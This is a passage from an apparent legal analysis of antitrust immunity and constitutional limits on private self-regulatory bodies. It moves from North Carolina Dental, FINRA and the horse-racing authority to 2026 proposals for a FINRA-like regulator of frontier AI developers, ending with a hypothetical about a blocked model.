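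One state responded to the ruling by sending complaints about its sixteen health boards to the public health commissioner. According to the National Law Review, the commissioner has fifteen days to decide whether to treat a board's decision as a proposal that she can modify or reject. This gives the state a real veto, but if she lets the fifteen days pass without examining the decision, an excluded competitor could argue that the state had only the potential to supervise. Both the FTC and private plaintiffs can bring such challenges. Mondaq reports that a federal district court refused to dismiss an antitrust suit over the Texas Medical Board's new telemedicine rules.

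The dentists argued that the threat of damages would discourage professionals from serving on state boards. Kennedy answered that the FTC was not asking for damages, and that a state could pay its board members' legal costs or supervise them well enough to secure immunity. He also relied on *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), in which doctors had warned that antitrust suits would deter them from reviewing one another's work. The Court had told them to take that argument to the legislature. Justice Breyer joined Kennedy's opinion, although he had accepted a similar argument from the underwriters in *Billing*. The easiest defense of this difference is that the SEC was regulating the underwriters' work, while no state official was reviewing the dentists' letters.

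### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, thought the case was simple because the board was a state agency and *Parker* protected state agencies. States had put practitioners on medical and dental boards since before the Sherman Act, partly because outsiders know too little to regulate a technical profession. In *Parker*, California could not start a marketing plan until at least ten producers asked for one, and the Court had not examined whether the growers controlled the program.

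Alito's history shows that Kennedy's rule was newer than the majority admitted, but it is weaker evidence that North Carolina had chosen to keep nondentists out of the teeth-whitening business. The legislature had not mentioned whitening, and the board had bypassed the commission that might have considered the question for the state. Granting the board immunity anyway would let six dentists set state policy on their own competitors.

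He had a stronger practical objection in the opinion on FindLaw. The majority had not said whether "a controlling number" meant a majority, whether dentists who paused their practices while serving were still market participants, or whether orthodontists who never whitened teeth would count. Eight months later, the FTC staff gave broad answers. A board member counts as a market participant if the board licenses her or regulates any service she provides, so the orthodontists would count, and so would a dentist on temporary leave.

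The staff also said that competitors can control a board without a majority. In one of its examples, a board has four outsiders and three electricians, but a new rule needs five votes. Since no rule can pass without an electrician's vote, the board needs active supervision. It may also need supervision if the outsiders routinely defer to the electricians, or if the electricians issue orders without telling the outsiders. Under this approach, a public majority on an industry body's board would not prove that the public members control it.

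Alito also asked why courts should look only at who sits on a board, since an industry can capture a regulator in many other ways. He called the majority's approach a "rather crude test for capture". That is a fair description, since the test catches the most obvious conflict of interest but misses some others. However, a court can check a board member's license much more easily than it can measure an industry's influence over an independent official.

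### How the supervision compares

| Case | Public involvement | What was missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Gerimedical* | Advice from a federally funded planning body | A regulator that had ordered or approved the refusal | No immunity; the lower court still had to decide the merits |
| *Northwest Stationers* | A statute that allowed rebates | A statute that authorized self-regulation | No per se violation shown; review under the rule of reason |
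| *North Carolina Dental* | State law created the board and gave it power | An official who reviewed the letters | No immunity; the FTC's order stood |

Active supervision is the most demanding of these standards because the state must have reviewed the particular restraint. Implied immunity under the securities laws can require much less, as the short-selling and options cases showed. The options exchanges won immunity for an agreement that an SEC rule prohibited. A similar agreement would probably fail the active supervision test, because a state could hardly adopt as its own policy a restraint that its supervisor prohibits.

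The doctrines differ because state-action immunity protects a restraint only if the state itself decided on it, and a state has not decided on something that no official has examined. But an antitrust suit can interfere with a federal agency's authority even over conduct the agency has never examined.

A federally supervised SRO therefore does not have to meet Kennedy's four requirements. Meeting them would still give it useful evidence, because an agency that has examined and approved a specific restraint can show exactly which decision an antitrust court would be overruling. Much of the exchanges' advantage in *Gordon* came from this kind of evidence.

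### What a fair hearing can and cannot do

A private body cannot make up for missing supervision by following fair procedures. Even if Blue Cross had given National Gerimedical a full hearing and a written decision, no regulator would have ordered or approved its conduct. The dental board had to follow several procedural statutes and still did not have immunity.

A hearing can still supply useful evidence when no statute authorizes self-regulation. The minutes of the stationers' meeting did not clearly show why the members had expelled Pacific, which left room for the claim that they were retaliating against a competitor. If the cooperative had stated its charge and heard Pacific's answer before the vote, a judge would have had a much better record for deciding whether the ownership rule was the real reason.

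## FINRA and the horse-racing authority: constitutional limits on private regulators

An SRO needs a supervising agency for constitutional as well as antitrust reasons. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much government power Congress can give to a private body. Such a body may help a public agency carry out the law, but only if the agency stays in control. Courts have recently applied this doctrine to FINRA and to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a newer SRO for thoroughbred racing. They mostly agree on how much control the agency must have over an SRO's rules, but they disagree on how much it must have over enforcement.

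### Two coal statutes

The doctrine dates from the 1930s, when Congress repeatedly tried to let struggling industries regulate themselves. A 1935 statute let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and unions representing a majority of miners agree on maximum working hours for every mine, including those whose owners had rejected the agreement. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to private persons whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

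Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new statute, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission made the final decision on prices and the boards worked under its authority and surveillance.

### Alpine Securities and the timing of SEC review

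Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, challenged FINRA under the doctrine. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had mistreated its customers, partly by charging unreasonable fees. The panel expelled the firm and ordered it to stop the misconduct. Alpine's appeal within FINRA suspended the expulsion but not the order. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of violating the order thousands of times and began an expedited proceeding to expel it immediately.

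Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but an expedited expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC ruled. The SEC could have suspended the expulsion during the appeal but did not have to.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that it was unconstitutional for FINRA to expel it before the SEC reviewed the decision. A firm that has already shut down gains little by winning its appeal, so FINRA would in practice have made the final decision on whether Alpine stayed in business. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the order or Alpine's time to request review had run out, but allowed FINRA to continue its hearing.

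The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the SEC must review fines and other lesser sanctions before they take effect. The court also did not resolve Alpine's claim that FINRA's hearing officers exercised government power without a constitutionally valid appointment, because Alpine had not shown that the hearing itself would cause it irreparable harm. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA was probably exercising executive power outside the President's control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

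*Alpine* makes it harder for an SRO to act quickly. In *Silver*, Justice Goldberg thought an exchange could hold a hearing soon enough to protect investors. After *Alpine*, FINRA must also wait for the SEC's review before it carries out an expedited expulsion, and a dishonest firm could harm more customers in the meantime. But the SEC can reduce that risk by reviewing the case quickly or asking a court for an injunction.

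### Control over the horse-racing rules

Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020 to create national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Authority, a private nonprofit corporation, writes the rules under FTC oversight. It sends each proposed rule to the FTC, which publishes it for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject it.

Originally, the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When the Authority proposed limits on the horseshoes allowed in races, the FTC told objectors that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule-making arrangement for this reason. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, copying a power the SEC has over FINRA.

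The Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that the amendment solved the problem. The horsemen's groups that brought the case objected that the Authority still wrote the first draft and that a bad rule might take effect before the FTC could change it. The court replied that the Constitution allows a private body to propose rules if an agency can overrule it. The FTC could also delay the date on which new rules take effect, giving itself time to change them.

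The horsemen also relied on *Carter Coal* to argue that the Act violated due process by letting people with a financial stake regulate their competitors. This argument failed because the Act does not allow the Authority's board to include anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers or any official of a racing industry group. The horsemen showed that some members had industry backgrounds, but not that they had a financial interest in the outcome. An SRO whose directors work for the firms it regulates would have a weaker defense against this claim.

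### Who enforces the rules

The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and suspensions, and sue for injunctions. It works through other organizations, including a private contractor that enforces the doping rules. A person it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then ask the FTC to review the case. Both can consider it afresh, but the penalty takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

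In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act gave a private body too much executive power, and it reached the same conclusion on reconsideration on June 11, 2026. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan reasoned that review of a fine comes too late to control the investigation, search and charge that led to it. He compared the Act to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, subject to later police review. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit, even with that review.

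Duncan also described a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. After its investigators searched the trailer, the Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, although he had bought the substance before the ban. The administrative law judge upheld the punishment, and the FTC declined to review it. In another case, the Authority fined a woman $55,000 and suspended her for 48 months, and she settled before the review ended. When people settle, the FTC may never decide whether the Authority was right to pursue them.

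The Authority compared itself to FINRA, but Duncan thought the SEC had much more control over FINRA's enforcement than the FTC had over the Authority's. The table gives his reading of the two statutes.

| Power | SEC and FINRA | FTC and the horse-racing Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the private body's rules | The SEC can do so | The FTC can do so |
| Investigating and issuing subpoenas | The SEC can act itself | The Act gives these powers to the Authority |
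| Suing violators in federal court | Only the SEC can sue | Only the Authority can sue |
| Taking over enforcement | The SEC can revoke FINRA's role | The FTC has no such power |
| Removing directors | The SEC can remove them for cause | Only the Authority's board can remove them |

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the enforcement provisions in 2023 and again in December 2025. In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, the court concluded that the FTC has the final say over the Act's key rule-making and enforcement provisions. Its 2023 opinion reasoned that the FTC could use its power over rules to ban overbroad subpoenas or give suspects more protection, and that it "could subordinate every aspect of the Authority's enforcement". That was enough to defeat the challenge to the statute as a whole, because such a challenge succeeds only if the statute has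 no possible valid application.

Duncan answered that the FTC cannot rewrite a statute by rule. Congress gave the Authority the power to sue, and in his view the FTC could not require it to get permission first. This is the strongest part of his opinion, because the Act gives the FTC no role in those suits before or after they begin. His argument is less convincing for fines, because the FTC can reverse a fine and can probably postpone it until after review, which was the protection Alpine needed. The Sixth Circuit's approach counts control that the FTC might never use, but a challenge to the whole statute depends on what the agency could lawfully do. A person facing a particular search or fine could still argue that the FTC had failed to supervise it.

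### The Supreme Court's remand and the later rulings

The Supreme Court has intervened in this dispute without resolving it. On October 28, 2024, it suspended the Fifth Circuit's first ruling on enforcement, according to *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block. On June 30, 2025, it vacated the appeals courts' judgments and told them to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided.

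That case concerned a private company that helped the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund for telephone and internet service. The company projected how much money the fund would need, and telephone carriers contributed based on those figures. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they took effect. The company made no policy and, in the Court's words, was "just doing arithmetic".

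Both appeals courts kept their earlier positions. In the Sixth Circuit, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit found no resemblance between the Authority, which searches barns, and a company that makes projections. The Eighth Circuit had sided with the Sixth in 2024 but had not ruled again when the Fifth Circuit issued its decision.

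In May 2026, Oklahoma and the other challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), filed that August, describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. The disagreement between the appeals courts gives the justices a good reason to take the case. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court confirmed that a private body must be subordinate to an agency, but it did not say how closely the agency must control investigations and charges.

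### A supervising agency that answers to the President

Eighteen days after the Fifth Circuit's decision, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that FTC commissioners' statutory protection from removal was unconstitutional. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, although the law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld this protection.

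Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President. Officials who help him exercise it must remain accountable to him, so he must generally be able to remove them. The FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, enforces statutes against private parties and collects large civil penalties. Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, but it may not assign them the President's work.

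The SEC also makes binding rules and enforces them against private firms, so the same reasoning should apply to its commissioners. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts acknowledged that some offices do not carry executive power, citing the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. An agency that supervised an industry's rules and penalties would probably not fit that exception.

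Congress therefore probably cannot guarantee that an SRO's supervisor will be independent of the White House. A new President could replace the commissioners and have the agency rewrite the SRO's rules, or press the agency to treat a favored company leniently. The agency would still have to follow its statute, and courts could still review its decisions. Removal power also lets the public hold the President responsible for what the agency does, because he can no longer say that he does not control it.

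*Slaughter* did not decide whether a private SRO's directors must answer to the President too. Its reasoning helps challengers somewhat, since an SRO that fines people under a federal statute also seems to be exercising executive power. An SRO could reply that the President controls the agency and the agency controls the SRO. The strength of that reply depends on how much control the agency actually has, which is what the Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about.

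### The Appointments Clause objection to an AI regulator

By the summer of 2026, several prominent people in government and industry had suggested a body like FINRA for frontier AI. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argued that such a body would be unconstitutional because FINRA is. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which had recently made the argument about FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

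Morgan's argument, unlike the horsemen's, rests on the Appointments Clause. The clause requires the President to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce the securities laws and write rules, but nobody appoints them in any of these ways. Morgan concludes that Congress cannot solve the problem by giving a private body the same work for AI, because "the presidency can't be privatized".

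The best reply is in the Fifth Circuit's horse-racing decision, even though that court struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. A racetrack company had argued that the Authority's directors were federal officers. Duncan rejected this under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by a special law to serve public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority was a Delaware corporation that existed before the Act passed, and the government appointed none of its directors. It was therefore private, and the Appointments Clause did not apply.

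The racetrack company warned that Congress could then avoid the clause by giving all executive power to a private corporation. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent this, because a private body may use government power only under an agency's control. If he is right, Morgan has chosen the wrong constitutional test for a truly private SRO. FINRA would probably count as private under *Lebron*, since it is privately incorporated and the government does not appoint its board, but Duncan did not say whether FINRA is constitutional.

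This reply should carry a lot of weight in the lower courts, which must follow *Lebron*, but it is less secure in the Supreme Court. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the clause covers anyone with significant and continuing federal authority, even a private person. Duncan wrote that only the Supreme Court could adopt that view in place of *Lebron*. After *Slaughter*, the justices might be more receptive to it. But Morgan overstates the position by writing as if it were settled that FINRA "itself is unconstitutional."

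The two constitutional tests make an AI SRO difficult to design, though no court has considered one. Stronger agency control helps under the nondelegation doctrine, but a statute that created the SRO and let an agency appoint most of its board could make it part of the government, and its directors would then need valid appointments. Congress called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board private, but the SEC appoints its five members. When the board's structure reached the Supreme Court in 2010, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. An AI SRO could avoid this problem if it remained a private corporation with its own board and an agency controlled its rules, investigations and penalties. Congress could also accept that the SRO was public and provide for its directors' appointment.

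### Supervision in antitrust and constitutional cases

An agency's control over an SRO helps the SRO defend against both antitrust and constitutional claims, but for different reasons. Implied immunity depends on whether an antitrust suit would interfere with the regulatory scheme Congress created. Under the nondelegation doctrine, courts ask whether a private body is using government power without enough public control. A constitutional challenger usually wants a court to stop the SRO from acting, rather than the triple damages an antitrust plaintiff may win for a lost business.

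Antitrust immunity and the constitutional limits differ most clearly on the timing of review. The SEC's power to review an expulsion is strong evidence for antitrust immunity, and the Second Circuit has sometimes found immunity where the SEC had power over a practice but had not regulated it. In *Alpine*, the SEC had full power to review the expulsion, but this was not enough because the review would come after the expulsion took effect. An SRO could therefore have a good antitrust defense for a sanction that the Constitution does not let it carry out before SEC review.

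A private body can also satisfy the Constitution but lack antitrust immunity. The health planners in *National Gerimedical* could only give advice, so they raised no obvious nondelegation problem but also could not protect Blue Cross from an antitrust suit. A trade group that uses no government power is in much the same position.

An express exemption from Congress can protect an SRO from antitrust suits but not from constitutional challenges. If the SRO loses a constitutional challenge, its members could also face antitrust suits over their later conduct, because an exemption or implied immunity may not survive the loss of the provisions that support it. The investment bankers' code lost its exemption this way in 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act partly because Congress had given trade groups too much lawmaking power.

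## Proposals for a federally supervised AI self-regulatory organization

Congress has set up SROs for stockbrokers, futures traders, power companies and horse racing. In 2026 several people proposed another for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A federal agency would supervise a private body, funded mostly by the industry, that would check new models for hazards such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. No court has ruled on such a body, so any claim about how antitrust law would treat it is an inference from cases about other industries.

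### The proposals

In April, Harvard Law School student Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition was making AI less safe. A company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing. He wanted Congress to require every large developer to join one SRO, so that none could gain by skipping the tests. The SRO would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already included every major developer except xAI.

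In June, Google proposed such a body in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a policy paper that links to Thomas's essay and calls the body a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Google's list of precedents includes FINRA, the electricity industry's reliability organization, state bar associations and the American Medical Association (AMA). Antitrust law treats these precedents differently from one another. State bars depend on state-action immunity. No federal agency approves the AMA's rules, and in 1979 the FTC ordered it to stop restricting doctors' advertising.

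That summer the government twice intervened to restrict new models. In June it froze Anthropic's most powerful ones with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA. He told Axios that he wanted it operating by the end of the year.

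Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, it was still unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

On July 30, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) supplied many of the missing details. The table compares Thomas's design with the plans from Google and Hassabis.

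| Feature | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers with a model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train | Developers of frontier models, with the same threshold at first | Developers whose models reach benchmarks the body sets |
| Supervisor | A Commerce Department agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but no agency named |
| Funding | A levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry |
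| Board | Independent majority, with elected industry directors | Independent and industry directors, in unstated proportions | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives |
| Rule approval | The agency approves every new rule and can write its own | Agency oversight, apparently with a veto | Not stated |
| Testing | SRO staff test models before deployment | Outside auditors check procedures each year, and later the models | Up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily |
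| Sanctions | The SRO imposes lighter ones; the agency handles suspensions and large fines | Not stated | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails |
| Appeals | To the board, the agency and a federal court | Not stated | Not stated |
| Antitrust | An exception in the statute | Not stated | Not stated |

Between April and July, Thomas changed his mind on two points. He first wanted a board seat for every member firm, but later wanted members to elect a smaller number of industry directors, with independent directors outnumbering them by two or three. He also dropped the idea of an entirely new agency, preferring to build one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models.

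He reasoned that after *Slaughter* the President can replace the leaders of any agency, so the SRO's own board offers the best protection from political pressure. Only the board could remove its members. That independence might count against the SRO in a nondelegation case, because the Fifth Circuit saw the FTC's inability to remove the horse-racing Authority's directors as a weakness compared with the SEC's power to remove FINRA's.

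Hassabis's essay does not discuss antitrust, which is surprising because the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies. Competitors who agree to develop their products more slowly are restricting output, which is treated about as harshly under antitrust law as price-fixing. A slowdown would probably need immunity more than any safety test would.

### The federal plans since June

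The administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. On June 2 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an AI SRO, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

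On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies can do all of this without an SRO. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

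Members of Congress have also made proposals. In July, two House Republicans introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

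Some advocates object to letting the industry write its own rules. In a September letter, ARI (2026), an AI policy group, and many other organizations asked the Senate to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but says it could not replace the rest.

If an agency set the standards and made the decisions itself, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because a federal agency's decision to block a model is not an agreement among competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such an agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency all the advantages of an SRO, but he doubts that it would let civil servants earn the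 roughly $1 million a year that he thinks good AI engineers cost.

### Why immunity needs a statute

If the President revived the draft order and created an SRO without Congress, the order could not exempt the SRO from the Sherman Act. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), which struck down the line-item veto, the Supreme Court explained that the Constitution gives the President no power to amend or repeal statutes. The President could tell the Justice Department not to sue the SRO, but an excluded developer could still sue for triple damages, and a later President could change the policy. The order would not support implied immunity either, because courts infer that immunity from a regulatory scheme that Congress created.

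Putting the body under the SEC would not support immunity for the Treasury plan unless Congress also gave the SEC a new power over AI models. The SEC's power over SROs comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which covers exchanges, associations of securities dealers and a few similar bodies, such as clearing agencies. A company that trains an AI model is not a securities dealer, and it does not need the SEC's permission to release the model. The SEC also has authority over companies that sell shares to the public, which OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering in July, according to Claims Journal. But that authority mostly concerns what companies tell investors, and in the private equity case Judge Harrington refused to infer immunity from disclosure requirements.

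Thomas suggests one partial alternative for the President, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense to antitrust suits. The defense exists only because Congress wrote it into the Act. It applies only if the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose, and it covers only what companies do to carry out the agreement. Developers could use such an agreement to design tests together, but it could not force any developer to join. Thomas proposes it as a first step toward legislation.

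He wants the eventual statute to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination. In his April essay, he wrote that FINRA can coordinate rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress put the SRO structure into a statute. That is only partly true, since the exchanges had to argue for immunity case by case. An AI SRO that copied the securities statutes would face the same uncertainty and would lack decades of court decisions about its own industry.

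With a narrow express exemption, developers would know before they joined which decisions could get them sued, and members would still be liable if they used their meetings to fix prices. Leaving immunity to the courts has one advantage for the public, which is that a judge can examine whether the agency is actually supervising the SRO, but a ruling might take years. An exemption is the better choice if Congress also ensures that the agency actually reviews what the SRO does.

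### A small developer's blocked model

Imagine that Congress requires every frontier model to pass an SRO's hazard tests before release. An agency approves the SRO's rules and can reverse its decisions, but the statute does not mention antitrust law. A company with forty employees submits its first frontier model. The SRO replies that the model failed a biological hazard test and that the company may not release it. The SRO refuses to reveal the test because the questions could help someone make a weapon. The company loses a contract worth $10 million in profit to a competitor whose vice president sits on the SRO's board. The company sues the SRO and its members for $30 million.

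Under *Silver*, the company would argue that the refusal was a group boycott, since the members agreed when they joined to enforce the SRO's decisions. The SRO could answer that the statute kept the model off the market, but the statute bars only models that fail testing, and the SRO decided that this one had failed. Justice Goldberg's reasoning would protect the testing rule, which Congress asked for, but not every refusal under it.

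The SRO has a much better reason for secrecy than the New York Stock Exchange had. Goldberg could not see how the exchange's silence served any purpose of the securities statute, while keeping dangerous questions secret serves the main purpose of the AI statute. But that reason does not justify refusing to discuss the result. If the SRO told the company only that its model had failed, the SRO would probably lose under *Silver* even if the model was dangerous. The company could then collect triple damages, as Justice Stewart complained a swindler could.

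*Silver* might not control the case, because the agency can review the refusal and Justice Goldberg's opinion left that situation open. The SRO would therefore rely on *Gordon*. A specific statutory power for the agency to approve tests that keep models off the market would mean little if every refusal were an illegal boycott. On Justice Stewart's reasoning in *Gordon*, that power could be enough for immunity from the first day, though Justice Douglas would have wanted proof that the agency was using it.

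The details of the agency's approval would then matter. If its staff had studied this biological test, questioned the pass mark and approved both, a jury that found the test unreasonable would be overruling the agency, and under *Gordon* the SRO would not have to prove that the test was necessary. But if the agency had approved only a one-line rule allowing the SRO to test for biological hazards, the suit would challenge a choice the SRO had made alone.

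*Billing* could extend the immunity further. The agency's legal power is clear, and the risk of conflict is considerable. Jurors would have trouble judging the science or a director's motives for voting against a rival's model. Directors who feared triple damages might approve a model they thought dangerous. Justice Breyer's fourth consideration refers to financial markets, so a court would have to adapt it to AI, and courts have applied *Billing* narrowly outside finance. But testing would be as central to this statute as the sale of new shares is to the securities laws.

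*Billing* would pose the greatest danger to the company if someone had rigged the test. For example, the vice president might have persuaded the staff to raise the pass mark just before they tested his rival's model. The agency would surely forbid that, but *Billing* protected even conduct that the SEC forbade, because juries might confuse it with lawful conduct. The SRO could argue that juries might also confuse rigged tests with honest ones. A court could avoid granting immunity by allowing suits when the misconduct is separable from ordinary testing, but Breyer rejected a similar proposal from the Solicitor General.

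On these facts, the SRO would probably have immunity if the agency had approved the particular test and could promptly review the refusal. Immunity would be much less certain if the agency had given only general approval.

### A new agency's missing record

In *Gordon* and *Billing*, the Supreme Court relied on evidence that the regulator was using its power, and a new agency would have no such evidence to offer. In *NASD*, the Court treated decades of SEC inaction as a regulatory judgment, but inaction by an agency in its first year would prove little. The Second Circuit accepted thin evidence of supervision in the short-selling case, but the SEC had by then been regulating securities for 75 years.

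No obvious supervisor has both the regulatory experience and the technical expertise. Thomas notes that the SEC knows how to oversee SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the expertise, but it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months.

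An agency could build a record fairly quickly if Congress required it to approve each important test in writing before the SRO used it. The agency could explain how the test would affect small developers and why a less restrictive one would not be enough. Sometimes rejecting a test or reversing a refusal would also help, since a court might otherwise suspect that the agency approved everything.

### Notice, outside review and speed

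The SRO can explain a refusal without publishing instructions for making a weapon. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings, findings that are confidential to the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. The company in the example could learn the type of hazard, the pass mark, its model's score and margin of error, and changes that might let the model pass. The SRO would withhold the test questions and any answers that amount to instructions.

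That would be far more than Harold Silver received, and it would let the company argue that the SRO had tested an old version or had switched off the model's safeguards. These arguments could well succeed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody has a settled method for assessing frontier models, that evaluators often report results without stating the uncertainty, and that a single test provides little information about a system that keeps changing.

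Hassabis also wants the body to write tests that developers have not seen, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. This is a weaker reason for withholding questions after a refusal, because he expects the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter. The body could then show the developer questions that it no longer uses, as long as they are not dangerous in themselves.

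Someone outside the SRO still has to see the withheld evidence, or an appeal would depend on the SRO's own account of it. Agency reviewers with security clearances could rerun the test, and the company could choose a cleared scientist or lawyer to examine the questions on its behalf. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get clearances, so some founders could not see the evidence themselves.

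A judge could read it privately, although Judge Bryan refused to read the exchange's file on Silver unless Silver could read it too. Courts accept more secrecy in national security cases. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the government had ordered a company with Chinese owners to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. A private SRO could not count on the same treatment for its secrets, because only the government can classify information.

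Deciding quickly enough may be harder than giving notice. The Washington Examiner column *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recommends that the agency review serious sanctions on AI companies before they take effect, as *Alpine* requires for expedited expulsions from FINRA. But letting a blocked developer release its model during the review would defeat the purpose of the test, and making the developer wait would itself be a penalty. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

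A Cato Institute commentary recommends that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. OpenAI accepted a similar restriction in 2026, when it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A limited release could work for any model that runs on its developer's own computers. For open-weight models, the only good protection is a fast decision. If the agency had 14 days to decide after a 30-day test, the developer would have an answer in 44 days, compared with the years John Saad waited.

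### Objections to the design

An SRO for AI might serve the companies it is supposed to police. Thomas expects it to have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence, whereas FINRA has thousands. Kahn cites a consulting firm's study of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled none in the first year, although the consultants thought at least thirteen qualified. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

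Thomas replies that officials can watch a dozen firms more closely than thousands. In his July design, independent directors hold a majority, the agency decides who must join, and computing providers fund the SRO. He also argues that developers want their rivals scrutinized, so some member will always benefit when the SRO enforces a given standard.

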